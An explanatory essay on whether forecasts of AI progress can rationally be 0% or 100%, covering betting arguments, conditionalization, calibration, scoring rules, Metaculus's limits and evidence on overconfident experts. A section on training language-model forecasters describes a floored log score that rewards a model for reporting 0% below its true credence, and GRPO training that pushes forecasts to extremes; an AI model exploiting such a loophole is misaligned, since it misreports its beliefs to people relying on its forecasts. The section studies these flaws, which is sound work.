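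A forecaster can reserve a credence of one for such statements and still accept the part of his argument that matters for AI. Test results, failed products and expert opinions all have finite likelihood ratios, so they can move a credence about a future capability very close to zero or one, but not to exactly zero or one. If a forecaster's credence is exactly zero, either she started there or she took some step other than weighing this kind of evidence.

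### Selling a bet for nothing

The betting argument against credences of zero and one grew out of an older argument about inconsistent credences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to more than one. She would therefore pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Together the bets cost her $105 and return exactly $100. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

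A credence of zero causes a milder problem. Suppose someone has zero credence that any AI system will pass a particular test by 2030. A bet that pays $100 if one passes is then worth nothing to her, so she should be willing to sell it for nothing. She can't make money from that sale, since she breaks even if no system passes and loses $100 if one does.

In 1955 Abner Shimony argued that people can avoid bets of this kind only if their credences are regular, meaning above zero for everything possible. John Kemeny argued the same year that regular credences are enough. Richard Pettigrew, in *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), calls the result an "almost-Dutch Book". Refusing the bet is never worse than selling it, and is better if the event happens.

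Pettigrew also extends the argument to zeros that nobody has stated. His example is about the weather, but the same thing can happen with AI timelines. Imagine a forecaster who gives AGI a 40% probability by 2035 and also 40% by 2040. She has never mentioned zero, but her two numbers leave nothing for 2036 to 2040. At her own prices she would:

- sell for $40 a bet that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2040
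- buy for $40 a bet that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2035

The two prices cancel out. If AGI arrives by 2035, the payouts cancel too, and if it hasn't arrived by 2040, neither bet pays. But if it arrives in 2037, she loses $100, and no date brings her a profit. She probably rounded both numbers, as most people do, and would deny being certain that AGI won't arrive in those five years, so the bets are a good way to find the mistake.

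Tang noticed a gap in Shimony's argument. The argument assumes that a person who is certain of something that could have been false might lose a bet on it, but nobody can lose a bet on her own existence. This exception doesn't apply to forecasts of AI capabilities, because a person can be certain about a capability, bet on it and lose.

Hájek's more serious criticism is that a bet that might lose is no sign of inconsistency. Some defenders of the ordinary Dutch book argument see a sure loss as such a sign, because the bettor puts two different values on the same thing depending on how it is described. But someone who sells a bet that might lose can agree that a loss is logically possible and consistently add that it doesn't worry her, because she is completely confident that it won't happen. An all-knowing God would accept the same bets and lose nothing. Calling the seller foolish assumes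 that she shouldn't be so confident, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, Hájek also rejects the other defences of regularity and argues that it conflicts with the standard Bayesian account of rational choice.

Easwaran suggests that she need not sell the bet. Her credence makes its expected value exactly zero, so expected value alone doesn't settle the choice. She can break the tie by noticing that one side of the bet can only lose and the other can only win. On this view, a person could hold a credence of zero and still sensibly refuse to give the bet away.

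Easwaran's solution stops working once someone offers the bettor a penny for the bet. If her credence is zero, selling at that price has a positive expected value however large the payout, even if paying it would ruin her. Few people who call an AI capability impossible would agree to such a sale, which suggests that their credence isn't zero. But this test hardly separates zero from extremely small numbers. Someone with a credence of one in a trillion who cared only about expected winnings would sell for a penny any bet with a payout below $10 billion. Real people also dislike gambling and fear ruin, so a refusal is only rough evidence about what they believe.

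### When learning itself creates certainty

The learning argument is in tension with the betting argument because it assumes conditionalization, and a person who conditionalizes on a piece of evidence becomes certain of it. If she reads that an AI system passed a test and conditionalizes on its having passed, her credence that it passed becomes one. She should then be willing to accept a bet that can only lose if the report was wrong, and no later correction can change her mind. Hájek notes that the philosopher John Earman saw this as a serious problem within Bayesianism.

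Richard Jeffrey's version of the rule avoids this by letting a person treat the evidence itself as uncertain. She works out her credence in H on the assumption that the report is true, does the same on the assumption that it is false, and averages the two according to how far she trusts the report. Suppose she starts at 0.1%. The test result would take her to 1.96% if it were real, and to 0.02% if the system had actually failed. If she is 95% sure of the report, her new credence is

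0.95 × 1.96% + 0.05 × 0.02% = 1.86%

This credence is slightly lower than if she had treated the report as certain, and she can still reverse the update if the report turns out to be false. But Jeffrey's rule can't raise a credence that starts at zero, because both of the conditional probabilities it averages are then zero.

### Can a credence of zero recover?

The usual formula for the probability of A given E divides by P(E), so it gives no answer when P(E) is zero. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi each developed theories that treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example of where this could be useful. Suppose a person spreads her credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin, from never landing heads to always landing heads. There are infinitely many biases, so her credence that the coin is exactly fair is zero.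 It still makes sense for her to say that, if the coin is fair, the probability of heads is one half.

In these theories a credence can rise from zero, but only when the person learns something else that also had a credence of zero. Easwaran uses this to reply to Lewis. If people can learn things to which they gave a credence of zero, then a credence of zero can change. If they can't, he argues, it isn't stubborn to refuse to believe such things because of other evidence.

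This reply does little for the forecaster who ruled out an AI chemist. The three results in the example were not events to which she gave zero. She might have thought each of them fairly likely. Even in Popper's theory, this rule still holds:

P(H given E) × P(E) = P(H and E)

If P(H) is zero and P(E) is above zero, P(H given E) must also be zero. The forecaster's credence that an AI chemist is coming will therefore stay at zero, even if she agrees that each result is 20 times as probable if one is coming. If she had also given zero probability to ever reading about a working AI chemist, reading about one could take her from zero to near certainty. She would then accept the capability once it existed, but no earlier sign of it could have raised her credence.

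Conditional credences might also let her say that an AI chemist is more probable than a contradiction, even though her credence in it is zero, because if one of the two is true, it has to be the AI chemist. Thong, in *Primitive conditional probabilities, subset relations and comparative regularity* (2023), accepts that such proposals rank possible events above impossible ones, but offers a counterexample in which they wrongly rank two possible events that can't both happen. Ranking the AI chemist above a contradiction would not help her learn from the three results anyway.

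Real people can do something simpler and admit that they were wrong. Someone who called an AI chemist impossible can look at the three results and replace her zero with something like 30%. This breaks the rule of conditionalization, but nobody has to follow that rule after discovering that they set up the problem badly.

Greco (2025) argues in *Humility and Complexity* that people with limited minds have to use credences of zero and one. Regularity would require a positive credence in every coherent hypothesis, including that one is a brain in a vat, and the calculations would be too hard to carry out. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard, so in practice every known general method becomes impossibly slow on large problems.

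Greco borrows a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett about robots that must rescue a battery from a room with a bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery. It knows the bomb is on the same wagon but doesn't work out that the bomb will come out too. A later robot tries to sort the relevant consequences of its plan from the irrelevant ones, and is still listing irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off. People avoid this problem by building a small model that leaves out most possibilities, which makes zeros unavoidable. For Greco, open-mindedness is a matter of how a person chooses and builds the model, so a forecaster can be open-minded even if her model contains zeros.

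This is a good defence of people who say "impossible" and later change their minds, but Bayes' theorem doesn't determine when they should drop a zero or what number should replace it. Two forecasters who started at zero and saw the same three results could move to 5% and 95% without either breaking any rule. A forecaster who started at 0.1% and saw those results has to move to 89%, and other people can check her arithmetic.

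If a forecaster who reports a credence of zero knows how she would react to new evidence, she can work backwards to the credence she should have today. Suppose she expects that three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would take her to 30%. Dividing odds of 30 to 70 by 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) gives a credence today of about 1 in 19,000, which means she never really held a credence of zero.

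It is therefore unfair to call most people who say zero dogmatic, though the charge does fit someone who would keep the zero after three, or even thirty, such results. It also applies to computer models, even if their designers are open-minded, because a program that only applies Bayes' theorem can't detect that its assumptions have failed. If its designer assigns zero probability to an AI chemist by 2030, the program will keep returning zero whatever the new results, until a person changes the number and runs it again.

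## Do calibration and scoring rules forbid forecasts of 0% and 100%?

Calibration alone does not rule out forecasts of 0% or 100%. Suppose a forecaster says "0%" about 500 things that AI systems might do by the end of the year, and AI systems do none of them. She is perfectly calibrated, because 0% of the events to which she gave 0% happened. Someone who says "100%" only about things that do happen is also perfectly calibrated.

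Calibration can even favor forecasts of 0% or 100%. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Her forecasts are more useful but worse calibrated, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true. If we add a third forecaster who gives the same five men 20% each and the other 95 zero, she is perfectly calibrated and tells us more than either of the others.

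*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) calls calibration a minimal requirement, because a weather forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster can also be calibrated in the long run even if some events forecast at 0% happen. If the 10th, 100th, 1,000th and every later power-of-ten event forecast at 0% happened, the proportion that happened would still shrink towards zero.

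An argument from calibration against forecasting 0% also needs the premise that no forecaster can know that her 0% forecasts are never wrong. If a small fraction of the events she calls impossible do happen, that fraction is a better probability than zero for the next such event, unless she can distinguish it from the others. The argument is hardest to make against a forecaster whose 0% forecasts have all been right so far.

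### How much a spotless record proves

Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has gone well for every patient so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that every practising surgeon use a rule that the Canadian statistician Hanley gave in 1983. If none of n patients has had a complication, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a complication is at most 3/n.

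The 3 in 3/n comes from the probability of n successful forecasts in a row. If each forecast independently fails with probability p, all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. An error rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

For the forecaster with 500 correct forecasts of 0%, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%. To lower it to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 resolved forecasts at 0% with no misses, which would take nearly six years at ten a week. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million forecasts. The limit falls as the record grows but never reaches zero.

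A record of AI forecasts is usually weaker evidence than its length suggests. The rule holds only if the forecasts fail independently, but one unexpected advance could falsify hundreds of them at once. A forecaster can also pad her record with easy cases. For example, three thousand correct predictions that no chatbot will win an Olympic sprint are little evidence about whether a chatbot will run a company.

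Deadlines can also bias a count of how often 0% forecasts are wrong. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can be settled before then only if it happens, so any 0% forecast on such a question that has already resolved was wrong. A fair count would include only forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

3/n is an upper limit, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be conservative may lead to worse decisions. They recommend a Bayesian estimate whose prior includes everything the person knows, since priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 500 successes, a prior that treats every error rate as equally likely gives an expected error rate of about 0.2%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 0.1%.

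The forecaster may also know something about a particular claim that makes it far less probable than the other things she calls impossible. She can then reasonably go well below 0.6%, but she needs an argument about that claim, because her record alone can't justify a forecast that low, let alone zero.

### Dawid's theorem

The statistician Philip Dawid proved a theorem in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that seems to undermine the premise about error rates. He showed that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose credences obey the rules of probability and who updates them by conditionalization, expects to be well calibrated. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains that she must give a probability of one to being well calibrated eventually.

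This is because her forecasts look to her like fair bets. Suppose she learns each outcome before she makes the next forecast. If an outcome counts as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then given everything she knows, she expects the outcome minus her forecast to be zero on average, like the winnings from a fair bet. Over a long series of fair bets, the average winnings per bet shrink to zero with probability one. This also holds if she looks only at the days on which she said 30%, so she is certain that in the long run the event happens on 30% of them.

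For forecasts of exactly zero, she is certain of something stronger, that she will never be wrong. She gives each of these events a probability of zero, and the probability that at least one of them happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, which is also zero. If someone tells her that she can't know this, she can reply, without contradicting herself, that she does.

Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence, with "destructive implications". Even a forecaster who never gives zero or one to any single event must be certain that she will succeed in the long run, and she must stay certain even if her record is bad. According to *Experts Don't Cheat*, she can learn something about the events from a bad record, but she can never conclude from it that she should change her method.

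*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that no prior can guarantee calibration whatever happens, so no method can guarantee that her certainty is justified. For example, if events happened exactly when she gave them less than a 50% chance, everything she called impossible would happen.

So the theorem is a poor defense of 0% forecasts. It shows that people can't determine whether to trust their own forecasts from coherence alone. Most people would change their methods after seeing a bad record, so they lack the certainty of Dawid's Bayesian, and the rule of three applies to them.

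Feedback also matters, and people forecasting AI in 2040 won't get any for years. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) reviews what happens when a forecaster doesn't learn the outcomes as she goes along. If she considers the events interchangeable, she expects to be calibrated only if she also considers them independent. For example, she might give 10% to each of 100 capabilities because she thinks there is a 10% chance of an explosion in AI progress that brings all of them, and that otherwise none will arrive. She is then sure that either all or none will arrive, so she knows her 10% forecasts will look badly calibrated. Links between events can't excuse forecasts of 0% in the same way, because the chance that any of the events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is still zero however closely they are linked.

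Dawid once proposed that a probabilistic theory is falsified if it gives probability one to an event specified in advance and the event doesn't happen. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Vladimir Vovk objected that this seems impractical because it requires a probability of exactly one. Dawid conceded that he "really didn't mean probability one". If someone gives an event one chance in a million and it happens, that is also good evidence against her, so forecasters don't need probabilities of zero to make their views testable.

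### What a zero costs

Calibration is measured over a whole set of forecasts, while a scoring rule also gives each forecast its own score. A proper scoring rule gives people the best expected score when they state their true credence. Forecasters mainly use two, the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better and zero is perfect.

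The Brier score and the log score penalize a 0% forecast very differently when the event happens. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes an imaginary football match between Brazil and Ghana in which one person gives 100% to a draw, and so 0% to a Brazil win. Brazil wins. This person gets −1 on MacKay's version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 down to −1. Their log score is minus infinity, and no number of later successes can make up for it.

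Now suppose the right credence in some AI capability is 1%, and a forecaster says zero. If AI systems reach the capability, her Brier score is 1, and otherwise it is 0, so her expected score is 0.01. If she had said 1%, it would have been

0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099

Forecasting zero therefore raises her expected penalty by 0.0001, the square of the difference between her forecast and the right credence. Under the log score, her expected penalty is infinite, because she has a 1% chance of losing infinitely many points.

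The table gives the expected cost of several forecasts when the right credence is 1%.

| Forecast | Cost in Brier score | Cost in log score |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001 | 0.22 |
| Zero | 0.0001 | Infinite |

Forecasting 0% for an event whose true probability is 1% worsens the expected Brier score by the same amount as forecasting 2% for that event, or 51% for a fair coin. The log score rules out 0%, because the penalty is infinite if the event happens. But it penalizes a forecast of one in a trillion surprisingly little, even though that forecast is almost as unreasonable.

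The infinite penalty gives a forecaster no reason to avoid 0% if she is sincerely certain that the event won't happen. She expects never to incur the penalty, and under a proper scoring rule she gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Like the argument from betting, the argument from scoring rests on an unsupported assumption that she ought to have some doubt. It works much better against rounding. A forecaster who believes 0.3% but reports 0% risks an infinite penalty by her own estimate and gains almost nothing.

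Proper scoring rules also encourage honesty only if people want the best average score. In a contest where only first place wins, they may do better by exaggerating. MacKay notes that someone in second or third place near the end of a tournament might change a 55% forecast to 100%, hoping to get lucky. If a contest has 50 independent questions, each about an event with a 2% probability, someone who answers 0% to all of them has a 36% chance of a perfect score, and so of beating everyone who answered honestly.

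### Which errors matter?

According to MacKay, the Brier score penalizes a small error equally at every probability, while the log score penalizes it in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability. Under the log score, a small error at 1% is therefore penalized about 25 times as heavily as an equal error at 50%, and the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero or one.

To see what these weights mean, suppose people use the forecast to decide whether to insure against some AI capability, and the price per dollar of cover varies from person to person. Each person buys if the forecast is higher than their price. If the right credence is 1% and the forecast is zero, it misleads only those who could have bought a dollar of cover for less than a cent.

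If the prices are spread evenly between $0 and $1, only 1% of people are in this position, and they lose half a cent each on average. The average loss over everyone is $0.00005. The Brier penalty, 0.0001, is twice that number, and the same is true for any other forecast.

The log score corresponds to prices that are concentrated near the two ends of the range. As many people face prices between 0.001 and 0.01 cents as between 0.01 and 0.1 cents, and the same number face prices in each smaller tenfold range. A forecast of zero misleads people in all of these infinitely many ranges, so their total loss is infinite.

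The Brier score suits someone whose decisions rarely depend on whether a probability is zero or 1%, such as a manager choosing software for next year. The log score suits someone who might stake everything on a forecast. MacKay compares the log score's infinite penalty to a gambler betting all his money on the wrong outcome and being unable to play again.

Skill at predicting rare events can have almost no effect on a Brier score, though many of the most important questions about AI concern such events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions about events with a 50% probability and 50 about events with a 5% probability. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% to all the other questions averages 0.125. Another forecaster answers 5% to every question about rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others. This forecaster averages about 0.1,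 which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

A proper scoring rule can even forbid forecasts of 0% while allowing 100%. MacKay describes one for earthquakes, under which a forecaster who says q receives 1 − q, plus the logarithm of q if an earthquake happens. If she says 0% and an earthquake happens, her score is minus infinity. If she says 100% and none happens, her score is zero. When the right credence is 99%, saying 100% lowers her expected score by only 0.00005. The case against forecasts of 0% and 100% therefore depends partly on which rule people choose, and honesty alone can't settle that choice, because all of these rules reward it.

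### Metaculus's limits

Forecasting sites that use the log score need some way to avoid infinite penalties. Metaculus does it by limiting the forecasts that people can enter, and its limits can be worked out from its published scores. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the "baseline score" for a yes-or-no question as

100 × (log₂ P + 1)

where P is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always scores 0. The worst possible score on the site is −897, which means that log₂ P is −9.97 and P is 0.1%. Giving 0.1% to one answer means giving 99.9% to the other, so the upper limit should be 99.9%. The formula gives this a score of 99.86, which matches the published best score of +99.9 after rounding. The FAQ also states both limits outright.

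Metaculus's limits barely lower forecasters' scores. Someone who is certain that an event won't happen has to enter 0.1%, and if she is right she scores 99.86 instead of 100. But the limits hide information, because an entry of 0.1% can mean one in a thousand, one in a billion or zero.

Many people shouldn't go as high as 99.9%. Metaculus calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the chance that the event won't happen is below about 1 in 250.

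For questions with a continuous range of answers, such as the date of an AI breakthrough, the site adds a small amount of probability evenly across the range to every forecast, so no date within the range gets zero, whatever the forecaster entered.

Even a forecaster who is rightly certain about an event has another reason to avoid 0% and 100%, because the people who grade the question may make a mistake. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of settling questions, and note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. If graders record the wrong answer 1% of the time, there is a 1% chance that they will record a "yes" for an impossible event.

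Paleka and colleagues work out how cautious a forecaster should be in a simple case where the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each answer has the same probability η of being recorded wrongly. If she moves every forecast below some limit t up to t, and every forecast above 1 − t down to 1 − t, her log score is best when

t = 2η/(1 + 2η)

A forecaster with a 1% error rate should never give a probability below about 2% or above 98%. She therefore shouldn't enter 0% on a forecasting site, but the error rate doesn't give her a reason to doubt that the event is impossible.

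### A cap that rewards zeros

Another way to avoid infinite penalties is to allow forecasts of zero and cap the penalty. However, the cap gives forecasters a reason to report zero when they believe the probability is higher.

Suppose that whenever a forecast gives the actual outcome a probability below some small number ε, the scorer uses ε instead. With ε = 0.001, the worst possible log score is ln 0.001, or about −6.9. A forecaster who says 0.1% and one who says zero both get that score if the event happens, but if it doesn't, the one who said zero gets a perfect score and the other gets slightly less. Lowering a forecast from 0.1% to zero therefore never worsens the score.

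For an event with probability q, the expected scores are:

- for saying zero: q ln ε
- for saying q, if q is at least ε: q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

When q is small, the last term is close to −q. Saying zero therefore gives the better score when ln ε > ln q − 1, which means q < eε, or about 2.7ε. With ε = 0.001, a forecaster should say zero for anything less probable than 0.27% and, by the same reasoning, 100% for anything more probable than 99.73%.

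If an event has a probability of 0.2%, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score (−0.0138) than an honest forecast (−0.0144). At 0.5%, the honest forecast does better, with −0.031 against −0.035. A more generous cap favors a forecast of 0% over a wider range of probabilities. With ε = 0.01, forecasting 0% gives a better expected score than honesty for any event with a probability below about 2.7%, which would cover many forecasts of what AI will do next year.

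Metaculus avoids this problem by limiting the forecast rather than the penalty. A forecaster who would like to enter 0% has to enter 0.1% instead, and gives up the small reward for complete certainty.

The problem matters for AI systems that learn to forecast by reinforcement learning, in which a computer program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air to search old news articles and forecast 1,028 events from Polymarket. In an appendix, they prove that a log score with a floor of ε is not proper. Their proof covers events with a probability below ε, for which a forecast of zero always has a better expected score than the true probability. The algebra above extends the result to about 2.7ε.

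They used a floor of 0.001 in some comparison runs, but trained their main model with the Brier score, which needs no floor because it is never infinite. The model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% on one set of test questions. However, the Brier score does little to discourage forecasts of zero. Their version adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question, forecasting 0% when the right credence is 1% raises the expected penalty by 0.0002.

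The model's instructions are much stricter about forecasts of 0 and 1 than its rewards are. They forbid it to give either probability to any outcome that is not "truly impossible or certain", and correctly state that the scoring rule penalizes confident errors most. But if an outcome occurs, the rule penalizes a forecast of 1% nearly as much as a forecast of 0. If the model does avoid zeros, that is probably due more to the instructions than to the score.

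The loophole matters little as long as the floor is low. A model would gain less than a thousandth of a point per question by using it, and few questions on betting sites are about events with a probability below 0.27%. The loophole would matter more for a model trained to forecast rare disasters, since a score with this flaw would train it to forecast 0% for many of them.

### Training that pushes forecasts to the extremes

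A training method can make a model overconfident even if the scoring rule is proper. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied a popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from the score of each answer. It then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores and makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

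The division causes the trouble. Suppose an event has a 70% probability, and a model gives two answers, 70% and 99%. Under the log score, the bolder answer is ahead by 0.35 if the event happens and behind by 3.4 if it doesn't. On average it loses by a wide margin:

0.7 × 0.35 − 0.3 × 3.4 = −0.78

But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation makes every win and every loss the same size. The bolder answer scores higher 70% of the time, so the training favors it. In larger groups the effect is weaker but has the same cause. As a model's forecasts move above 50%, its scores vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty that would otherwise correct overconfidence.

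Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model could output any forecast from 1% to 99%. After training with standard GRPO, it forecast 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. The average gap between its forecasts and the actual frequencies was 0.24. When they removed the division, the gap fell below 0.01.

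They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from real experiments to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect cells. The gap was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. In both tests the share of correct yes-or-no predictions barely changed, so anyone who checked only that share would have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues found the same thing with real-world events. They show mathematically that, when a question has several possible answers, the division can make forecasts either too extreme or too cautious. In their runs, it made the forecasts too extreme. With the log score as the reward, the final Brier score was 0.78 with the division and 0.69 without it, and accuracy did not differ significantly.

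A language model's near-certainty about a future AI capability may therefore come from how its developers trained it rather than from evidence. In the test with artificial questions, a forecast of 99% meant only that the event was more likely than not.

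## How often have "impossible" and "certain" forecasts been wrong?

People who say they are certain are often wrong. In experiments published in 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then asked how sure they were of their answers. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people who were 100% sure were right only 70 to 85% of the time.

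The psychologists wondered whether people had misunderstood probabilities, so they ran a second experiment using odds. Each question named two causes of death, such as leukemia and drowning. People chose the more common one and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right only 85 to 90% of the time, which justified odds of only about 6 to 1 up to 9 to 1. Many were willing to bet money on their odds.

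Some of these questions were easy to get wrong. For example, people confuse absinthe with amethyst, a precious stone. People are wrongly certain more often on such questions than in everyday life, where most of what they are sure of, such as their own address, is true. The questions also had answers already, whereas forecasts are about events that haven't happened yet.

### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped to set up LEAP, collected forecasts from political and economic experts for about 20 years. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019) reports that 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and that more than a quarter of their "sure things" failed to happen. A review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting* gives the failure rate for "sure things" as about 27%, and says the study covered 82,361 predictions from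 284 experts.

Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock usually gave the experts three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping its position or strengthening it. The experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Since one of the three had to happen, an outcome picked at random would happen a third of the time. Outcomes the experts called impossible happened less than half that often, so their judgments were better than chance but much less accurate than they thought.

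Epstein is too harsh in calling the experts "horrific forecasters". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

The scale also makes "impossible" ambiguous. It had no option between 0 and 1 out of 10, so an expert who thought an event had a 4% probability had to answer either 0% or 10%. Most would presumably choose the nearer number. A zero could therefore mean anything from literal impossibility to a probability of almost 5%.

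Rounding can't explain the whole 15%, however. If every zero stood for a credence just under 5% and the experts were well calibrated, about 5% of those events would have happened, a third of the actual figure. "Nearly impossible" might also include ratings of 1, which could stand for credences of up to 15%. But if those credences were spread evenly between zero and 15%, only 7.5% of the events should have happened.

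In a smaller exercise, in 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a few dozen people whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 or 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether borders would change. Some complained that the scale was too coarse for such unlikely events, and he told them to round down to zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 0.1. Of all the answers, 65% were zeros.

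These zeros did much better. Tetlock and colleagues measure calibration by squaring the gap between each forecast and how often events given that forecast happened, then averaging across forecasts. No group scored worse than 0.003. If 65% of a group's answers were zeros and a fraction x of those events happened, the zeros alone would contribute 0.65x² to the score, so x could be at most about 7%.

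The main reason is probably that Tetlock chose slow-moving events. Even over 25 years, only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. The share of events called "impossible" that happen therefore depends on the questions as well as the forecaster.

### Certainty in a forecasting tournament

Tetlock's original experts had no training in probability, little feedback and no reward for accuracy. Forecasters with these advantages might use 0% and 100% more carefully. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years. IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, set the 344 questions, which included whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011.

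Forecasters saw their scores regularly, and public leaderboards ranked them. They were very well calibrated on average, with 65.4% confidence in the outcome they thought most likely and 63.3% accuracy. But they were completely certain in 7.8% of their forecasts, or about 38,600, and only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of the forecasts they made with 95% confidence.

The most confident forecasts did worst when people made them soon after a question opened. Moore and colleagues suggest that these forecasters were taking a bold risk in the hope of a very good score. That would make sense for someone who mostly wanted to top the leaderboard.

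Before forecasting, some of the volunteers, chosen at random, took an hour of online training that warned them about overconfidence. Training reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 among people working alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 among people working in teams. But in every group, accuracy fell as confidence approached 100%. People who considered themselves experts on a question did no better than the others.

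IARPA wanted difficult questions, so it had tried to exclude those with a probability below 10% or above 90%. The forecasters who were certain were therefore certain about questions that IARPA considered open. The 38,600 forecasts also covered only 344 questions, so one surprising event could make hundreds of them wrong.

The 16% failure rate is therefore too high for most things that people consider certain. Imagine someone who calls 1,000 events impossible. Everyone agrees that 900 of them are impossible, and none of those happen. Informed people disagree about the other 100, and 15 of those happen. This person is wrong about 1.5% of all the events, but about 15% of the disputed ones. An AI capability that some researchers are trying to build, and that others expect them to achieve, belongs with the disputed events.

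### Low forecasts of AI progress

The best-documented recent surprise about an AI capability comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related developments, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 of them as superforecasters and 89 as experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

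One question in the forecasting tournament was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems. The medals were unofficial, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, but the forecasting tournament's organizers counted the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

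Both groups also gave low probabilities to the scores that language models achieved on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects), and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts).

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
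| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An earlier experiment found the same bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, describes how the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores with the results from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were furthest off. Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Forecasts from the Metaculus crowd were among the best calibrated.

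The superforecasters' 2.3% was about how soon an olympiad gold would happen, and they could still change their minds, so it doesn't show that they thought a gold was impossible. Before the event, other forecasters had come to expect a gold at about the time it happened. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) set a harder test by requiring that the model be public, and at one point its 21 forecasters had a median of December 2025.

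### The Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP's 2025 forecast concerned much harder mathematics. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The median superforecaster also gave about 20% for 2030. Tetlock and Karger report that a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less for 2030, while another quarter gave 50% or more. For 2040, the lowest quarter gave 30% or less and the highest quarter gave 81% or more.

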